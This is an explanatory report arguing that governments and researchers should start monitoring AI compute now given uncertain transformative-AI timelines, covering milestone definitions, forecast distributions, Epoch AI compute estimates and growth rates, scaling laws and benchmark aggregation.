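# Compute trends and faster-than-expected transformative AI: the case for monitoring when timelines are uncertain

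## Transformative AI, compute and the argument in outline

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, and published forecasts range from the next few years into the next century. Developers are building AI systems with fast-growing amounts of computing power, or compute. Compute depends on chips, buildings and electricity, so outsiders can measure much of it. Some researchers therefore argue that, because transformative AI could arrive early, governments and independent researchers should start tracking compute now, without waiting for agreement on when it will arrive.

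### Transformative AI and the milestones near it

The usual definition comes from a grantmaker's attempt to decide how much AI mattered. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked which developments in history had been the most significant, settled on the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to those. Since "comparable" leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which any one of three things would be enough:

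- AI systems could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives a transition of that size.
- AI systems could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its core, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

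None of these requires a humanlike mind or even broad ability. A system that excelled at a few branches of science could qualify even if it did nothing else well.

The comparison with history is still imprecise. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found all four definitions then in use ambiguous and drew on economic history for a more precise one. They count a change as transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it. Irreversible changes still differ enormously in scale. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy but left most of the economy alone, whereas electricity spread through nearly every industry. The Industrial Revolution did more than either, sharply accelerating the long-run growth of both world output and war-making capacity. Forecasters who speak of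 transformative AI generally mean change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, a far stronger claim than consultants make when they say that AI is transforming banking.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a different kind of milestone because it concerns what a system can do rather than its effects on the world. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that this wording leaves open which work counts and how much of it is "most". Researchers who ask people for dates have had to write more precise tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a standing panel of AI experts and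 of forecasters with strong records, uses one such test. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, uses two more, which AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, calls high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour.

An automated AI researcher is a still narrower concept. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the later system would take more initiative and could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. By August, OpenAI's researchers had handed their AI agents more work at every stage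 of research but still seldom gave them high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a related milestone, the automated coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

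| Milestone | Test | A published date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | Sets its own research questions and runs experiments with less supervision | March 2028, OpenAI's own target |
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute words it | Outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, the experts' median if it comes before 2100 |
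| High-level machine intelligence | Accomplishes every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Transformative AI | Brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | At least a 10% chance by 2036, as Karnofsky judged in 2016 |

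The date depends on the choice of milestone for several reasons, the most obvious being the delay between a capability and its effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may spread much faster because software travels over existing networks (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), but some delay is likely. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

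The order of the milestones isn't fixed either. Transformative AI could come after AGI if firms and governments are slow to use what the laboratories have built, or before AGI if a system speeds up a few important sciences. An automated AI researcher might exist inside one company while the rest of the economy looked much as before. It could then bring the later milestones forward by speeding up the research that leads to them.

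The wording of a survey question affects forecasts in ways that have little to do with technology. Researchers in the Grace survey put 69 years between machines that could do every task and machines that could fill every occupation. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two milestones would seem to fall together. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires, but respondents were asked only whether people could build the machines. Much of the gap must come from how respondents react to the wording. So a date for AGI, or for the automation of AI research, cannot simply be used as a date for transformative AI.

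### What a timeline is, and what its median leaves out

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone is reached. People usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. Two forecasters can share a median of 2050 even if one gives a 2% chance of arrival before 2035 and the other gives 20%. Anyone deciding what to have ready by 2035 needs to know which forecaster to believe, and the median doesn't help them decide.

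In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 0.8 gives overall probabilities of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is rough, because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people. The overall chance by 2050 is below one half, so the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would slightly overstate it. The headline would also leave out the one-in-five chance that AGI arrives within about thirteen years.

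The forecasts in the Grace survey have the same shape. Respondents in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027, just four years later, and a 50% chance by 2047. Karnofsky had already argued from the early part of the distribution in 2016, writing that very high uncertainty about the date was the only defensible position and that a chance of at least 10% within twenty years was an important part of the case for treating AI risk as a high priority.

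### Compute and how to count it

The unit of compute is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.2 takes one FLOP. Lennart Heim's series of posts *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) compares a quantity of operations to a distance. The time needed to cover it depends on the chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second. A chip running at full speed at 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Real chips perform fewer because their arithmetic units often sit idle while numbers move to and from memory, so anyone who estimates compute from a count of chips has to allow for the idle time.

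Developers use compute in three main ways. Training compute is the total FLOP used to adjust one model's internal numbers until it performs well. Experiment compute is used for other research runs, in which developers try out designs and settings before committing to one. Inference compute is used to run the finished model each time someone uses it. If a hypothetical developer used 20 units of compute to train its main model, 50 for experiments and 30 for inference, an outsider who knew only the training figure would see just a fifth of the total.

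These uses now overlap more, because running existing models has become part of the work of making new ones. Help Net Security reports that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was consuming more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices the company charges outside customers.

Because the quantities are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of 10²⁴ FLOP. People describe growth in compute by its doubling time. If compute doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d*. With a doubling time of six months, compute grows fourfold in a year and by an order of magnitude in about twenty months.

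A count of FLOP leaves out an important factor, algorithmic progress, which is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim cites a measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who trained newer image-recognition models until they matched AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. The best of the newer methods needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had.

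Effective compute takes account of this. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a chosen base year. Training compute itself depends on how much money developers spend and how many FLOP each dollar buys, so that:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

Suppose a developer doubles its spending on a training run, chips deliver 1.5 times as many FLOP per dollar, and methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then rises ninefold, but an observer who counted only FLOP would record a threefold rise.

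### Where the argument came from

Heim wrote *Transformative AI and Compute* during a summer fellowship at Stanford, after about 300 hours of research, and described its conclusions as between exploratory and a best guess. It is an early statement of the argument because it joined compute forecasting with AI governance.

Heim worked from a dataset of 57 AI systems and found that the compute used in final training runs had doubled every 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021, slower than the 3.4-month doubling time OpenAI had reported in 2018. To connect such trends to dates, Heim used Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative system and when that much will be available. Heim acknowledged that developers rarely published the compute behind their models, that most entries in the dataset were estimates, and that the choice of which systems to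 include affected the trend.

*Transformative AI and Compute* judged compute easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. AI computing needs physical space and a great deal of energy, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. Compute is also unusually simple to measure because it varies only in amount. Heim wanted researchers to disclose the compute they used, and thought that governments might eventually restrict less cautious developers' access to it. Monitoring requires only the information. Also in 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments measure and monitor AI development themselves.

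### The argument in five premises

In compute monitoring, governments or outside researchers regularly collect data on AI chips, data centres and training runs. One argument for starting now is as follows.

1. **Compute drives capability.** Developers who use more compute generally get more capable AI. Other causes may matter as well, so long as compute matters enough for its growth to be informative about where AI is heading.
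2. **The date of transformative AI is uncertain, with a real probability that it is early.** "Real" here means large enough for a sensible planner to prepare for, even if the median lies decades away.
3. **Outsiders can observe compute, and partly in advance.** Companies have to order chips, put up buildings and secure electricity before they can train a model with them.
4. **Monitoring takes time to build.** An agency needs trained staff, access to data, methods of estimation and a run of past measurements against which to judge new ones.
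5. **Being unprepared costs more than preparing too soon.** If transformative AI arrives early and nobody has been watching, the loss is greater than the waste from having set up monitoring years before anyone needed it.

Conclusion: governments and outside researchers should start monitoring compute now.

Compute's link to capability and its visibility are meant to explain why compute should be monitored. The uncertain date of transformative AI, the time needed to build monitoring and the unequal costs are meant to explain why monitoring should start now. Someone could accept that compute matters and still reject the conclusion that monitoring should start now, for instance because they think a competent ministry could set up adequate monitoring within a few months of a clear warning.

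The more the harm of being unprepared outweighs the burden of unneeded monitoring, the smaller the probability of early arrival that would justify acting, so even someone who thinks early arrival unlikely can accept the argument. The argument supports only measurement, and leaves open whether governments should ever limit how much compute a developer may use.

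## How much compute AI uses and how fast it has grown

Almost every compute figure for a recent training run is an outsider's estimate. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute whose database covers more than 3,700 models going back to the 1950s. Arguing from compute trends therefore requires knowing how Epoch AI makes its estimates and how wrong they could be.

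### Estimating a training run

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes part of the database, describes two main methods. One is to count the operations that training requires. A language model consists of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then runs backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, at a cost of about 4 FLOP more. This gives a rule of thumb:

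training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those models only the parameters in use count.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes an average of 40%.

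Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta disclosed enough for both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

For the hardware method, the chip count is 16,384 of Nvidia's H100s, as Rahman notes in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second when it stores each number in 16 bits, the usual format for training at the time. Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours, which comes to a little over 78 days, or 6.8 million seconds, on that many chips. At 40% utilisation:

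16,384 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (6.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The results differ by about 16% and would be equal at 35% utilisation. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually means guessing the utilisation.

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or the hardware used to train it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to which training used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 95 days at 40% utilisation would give about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 2.1 × 10²⁵, which implies the chips ran at about a third of their peak.

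### How large the errors are

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates and gives each grade a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The range is within a factor of 3 of the estimate if the developer states which chips it used and for how long, a factor of 10 if the inputs come from a leak or the size of a data centre, and a factor of 31 if the estimate is a best guess, such as one based on the compute of a model with similar abilities.

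When developers disclose almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its scores on standard tests, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute was known, hiding each figure in turn and estimating it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error among the published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the method put at 4.6 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, so their scores may be a weaker guide to their training compute. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model in September 2024. The method therefore stopped working for many leading models at about the time it was most useful, when developers were disclosing little.

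Estimates of training compute from other evidence can be just as imprecise. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a ninefold range, based on Anthropic's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one Epoch AI list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another gives 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much.

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, an error by a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, a factor of 10 about seventeen months, and a factor of 31 just over two years. One poor estimate barely changes a trend fitted to hundreds of models, because overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. They won't cancel out if the estimates for recent models whose developers disclose little are all too high or all too low.

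### The growth record

*AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) reported the first widely cited growth rate, a doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11.5 times a year, but growth did not stay that fast. OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At the 2018 rate, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about fourteen times lower.

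One plausible reason for the faster early growth, which Epoch AI offers tentatively, is that early experiments were tiny compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed. Outliers also distorted the early record. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used most of its compute to simulate games for training data. Epoch AI excludes it from its preferred trend for the largest models. Including it makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

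Jaime Sevilla and colleagues found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010, in line with the improvement of chips. With the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, the doubling time fell to about six months. Around 2015, companies began to train a separate class of very large models, whose training compute started much higher and doubled about every ten months.

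The slow rate of that third era depended on which models counted as large. In a 2024 update with three times as many estimates, Epoch AI used a simpler rule, defining frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. By this rule, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024, slowing to 4.2 a year after 2018. Language models started out smaller than the largest systems of other kinds, and their training compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from mid-2017 until they caught up around mid-2020. Their growth then slowed to a factor of about 5 a year.

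Epoch AI then checked whether its recommended growth rate, 4 to 5 times a year, could reproduce the size of later models. Starting from GPT-3, fourfold growth gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10²⁵. The estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵, lies between the two. However, the rate came from data that included GPT-4, which weakens the check. Using only data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have estimated growth of 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, depending on which models it looked at. Those rates put the largest training run of March 2023 between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecaster in 2020 would therefore have been right about the rough scale, but with an uncertainty of nearly an order of magnitude after less than three years.

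According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times a year), doubling every 5.2 months. This rate is at the fast end of the summary above. Total growth since 2020 is about 10,000-fold.

### The largest known run

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public compute estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026, more than a year later. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

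Either developers have stopped making single training runs so much larger, or they have made larger runs without disclosing them. Both explanations are plausible. Transformer reported that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025 would have needed at least 200,000 chips and would probably have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving its users. OpenAI has since acquired several times as much hardware, so this constraint has weakened. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that the company trained its Mythos model with around 10²⁷ FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that model's abilities, notes that this roughly matches the long-run trend, but found no reliable estimates for recent models.

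Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also notes that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. The fivefold rate is therefore well supported up to that point but closer to an extrapolation afterward.

### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A developer can enlarge a training run by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured each of these in the largest models since 2018. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the length of runs by 1.53 and the speed of the chips by 1.41. These rates multiply to 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch AI found for training compute directly. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, since many models lack a figure for one or more of the three. Utilisation may also have improved by a factor of around 1.1 a year, although only 22 models had an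 estimate for it.

Because the factors multiply, Epoch AI compares their contributions on a logarithmic scale. More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third, and faster chips for the remaining quarter or so. Most of the growth has come from developers using more chips for longer, which depends far more on budgets and business plans than on chip engineering. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because past about nine months a developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

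Growth in training compute can be split into growth in spending and growth in the performance per dollar of AI chips. On the dashboard, the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5 times a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49 times a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute, although the match is partly luck because the periods differ. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* explains that its cost figures include only a share of the cluster's price, based on how long the run lasts, so a longer run on the same machines costs more. That page gives an older and much slower growth rate for spending, 2.4 times a year.

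Epoch AI calculates average performance per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Growth has been less steady than the annual rate suggests. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100.

### The supercomputers behind the runs

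A large training run needs thousands of connected chips, usually at one site. Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of 500 such AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, using company announcements, existing lists and web searches. Each system had to contain chips suited to AI, be on a single campus and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

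The performance of these leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, and power demand doubled every year. In January 2019 the system with the most chips was Summit, at a US government laboratory, with 27,648 chips and a power demand of 13 megawatts. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power demand of about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households use. Companies owned less than 40% of the performance in the dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The United States had about three quarters of the total, and China had 15%.

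The compute used in training runs grew more than fourfold a year, while system performance grew by a factor of only 2.5. Much of the difference comes from what Pilz and colleagues measured. The 2.5 figure covers systems of all owners and counts only calculations on 16-bit numbers, but over the same years developers began to train with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. The performance of company-owned systems, measured in whichever format they ran fastest, grew by a factor of 3.0 a year. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year, and 3.0 × 1.4 gives 4.2, the same as the growth in training compute after 2018. The largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, so the size of the biggest machine did not yet limit developers.

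The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers government systems better than private ones. Because it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs, its growth rates for leading systems are more reliable than its shares by country or owner, though Pilz and colleagues did check the country shares against other data. Growth at the leading edge has since sped up. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s.

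### The world's supply of AI chips

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Measured this way, the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Growth is also uneven from quarter to quarter. For example, the chip designer Broadcom doubled the computing power of its shipments of Google's TPUs between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's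 *Data Insights*.

The slowdown in sales growth took time to show in the total stock of chips. Suppose the world bought 1 unit of capacity in 2022 and 6 units in 2023, and purchases then grew 2.5 times a year, to 15 units in 2024, 37.5 in 2025 and about 94 in 2026. The stock would grow from 7 units at the end of 2023 to 22 a year later, then 59.5 and then 153. That is growth of 3.1 times in 2024, 2.7 times in 2025 and 2.6 times in 2026, even though growth in purchases dropped to 2.5 times immediately. Epoch AI's estimates of the real stock's growth have fallen similarly, from about threefold in 2025 to 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026.

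Most of the 2.5-fold annual growth in compute comes from higher spending. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter on frontier labs. If performance per dollar also improves 1.49 times a year, compute grows about 2.5 times a year (1.7 × 1.49). This is only a rough check, because capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment.

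### Why the rates differ

These rates describe different things. In the table below, the supercomputer figure comes from Pilz and colleagues and the others from Epoch AI.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of frontier language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5× | How large is the next leading model likely to be? |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5× | How much must a developer spend to keep up? |
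| All compute used by OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | about 4× | How much training, research and service can one leading developer support? |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | How large a run can one site handle? |
| Capacity of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5× | How fast is the world's supply expanding? |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | How fast would purchases of compute grow if spending stayed flat? |
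| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | How much work can AI agents do at once? |

Leading AI developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply as long as their share of it keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose 17-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI was then using about 10–15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. Their share cannot keep rising indefinitely, which is one of the limits on future growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

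The compute used in a single training run can in turn grow faster than its developer's total compute, if the run lasts longer or uses a larger share of the developer's chips. This has been possible because final training runs use a small part of what developers have. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. The runs are smaller still relative to the world's compute. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips. At 40% utilisation, in 16-bit calculations, that many H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, and Grok 4's training would have taken about 0.2% of it. The world's supply of chips therefore reveals little about the size of the largest run, and the fivefold growth of the largest runs is a poor guide to how much AI the world can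 use.

Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The gap is largely due to newer chips being better suited to running agents. The index, introduced in November 2026, covers memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP per second. Memory matters because a model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends especially long idle while it fetches the model's parameters for each token. Agents lengthen the wait because they keep long records of their work, which the chip must also fetch.

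## How added compute becomes added capability

Developers can forecast, often closely, how much better a language model will predict text if they train it with more compute. Forecasting what the improved model will be able to do is much harder. Inferring from a FLOP count that AI can do a day's work takes several steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### From compute to prediction error

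A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its error on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. The error is 0 if the model gave that token a 100% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%. Researchers call the average error over a large body of text the loss, L.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from a model's size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

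L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody could guess every next word.
- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this error is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from the limited amount of training text, with B and β playing the same parts.

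In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the original Chinchilla fit and found that the published constants matched the data poorly. They estimated E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With α at 0.348, doubling the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of the error due to limited model size.

Now suppose a developer has ten times as much compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so N × D can rise tenfold. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, the lowest error comes from splitting the increase almost evenly, with about 3.3 times as many parameters and 3.1 times as many tokens. Each of the two shrinking terms then falls by 34%. In general, with the best split, the error above E is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.18. The formula gives these results:

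| Training compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Error above E | Total error L | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.143 | 1.960 | 14.1% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.095 | 1.912 | 14.8% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.0 trillion | 16 trillion | 0.063 | 1.880 | 15.3% |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes a third of the reducible error, but total error falls by only 2.4% in the first step and 1.7% in the second. If training compute grows fivefold a year, each step takes about seventeen months. A developer who used the whole increase to train a bigger model on the same amount of text would still get about five sixths of the improvement in the first step.

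These figures extrapolate far beyond the models used in the fit, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. Other kinds of text or model design would also give different constants. Developers have still relied on such extrapolations and found them accurate. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. According to thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI has since published how its models' perplexity after this stage of training has improved over time, and has proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, where L is the loss, and it falls from 7.1 to 6.6 in the table.

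### From prediction error to tasks

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill, so a change in the typical probability from 14.1% to 14.8% doesn't show whether a model has learned to debug a program. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.00045, about a hundredth of the improvement in the table's first step, so a model could learn arithmetic almost completely without any visible change in L.

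Some abilities also seemed to appear unpredictably. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models' scores on a test of short arithmetic problems stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. If important abilities generally appeared like this, smooth growth in compute would do little to help predict them.

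Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. For example, a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right might rise steadily with scale, from 50% to 70% to 90%. If only a fully correct answer counts and errors are independent, its score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gave credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

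All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but those scores are often the ones that matter, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit is a failure. But Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tests models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even under smooth scoring rules. A developer who wants to know when a task will become feasible therefore needs fine-grained measurements on that task from smaller models. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, predicting its success rate from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Outsiders seldom have such a series of models, so they look at finished products and try to summarise what these can do.

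### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark, or standard test, is informative only for the few years after it stops being too hard for every model and before it becomes too easy, so measuring a long trend requires combining many tests. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024, every leading model has scored between 88% and 93%, which is near the ceiling because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

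The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a statistical model that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. They assume that each AI model *m* has one capability, C, that each benchmark *b* has one difficulty, D (not the D of the scaling law), and that the gap between them determines the score:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty.

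Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they share no benchmark, because models released between them were tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would fit the data equally well, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

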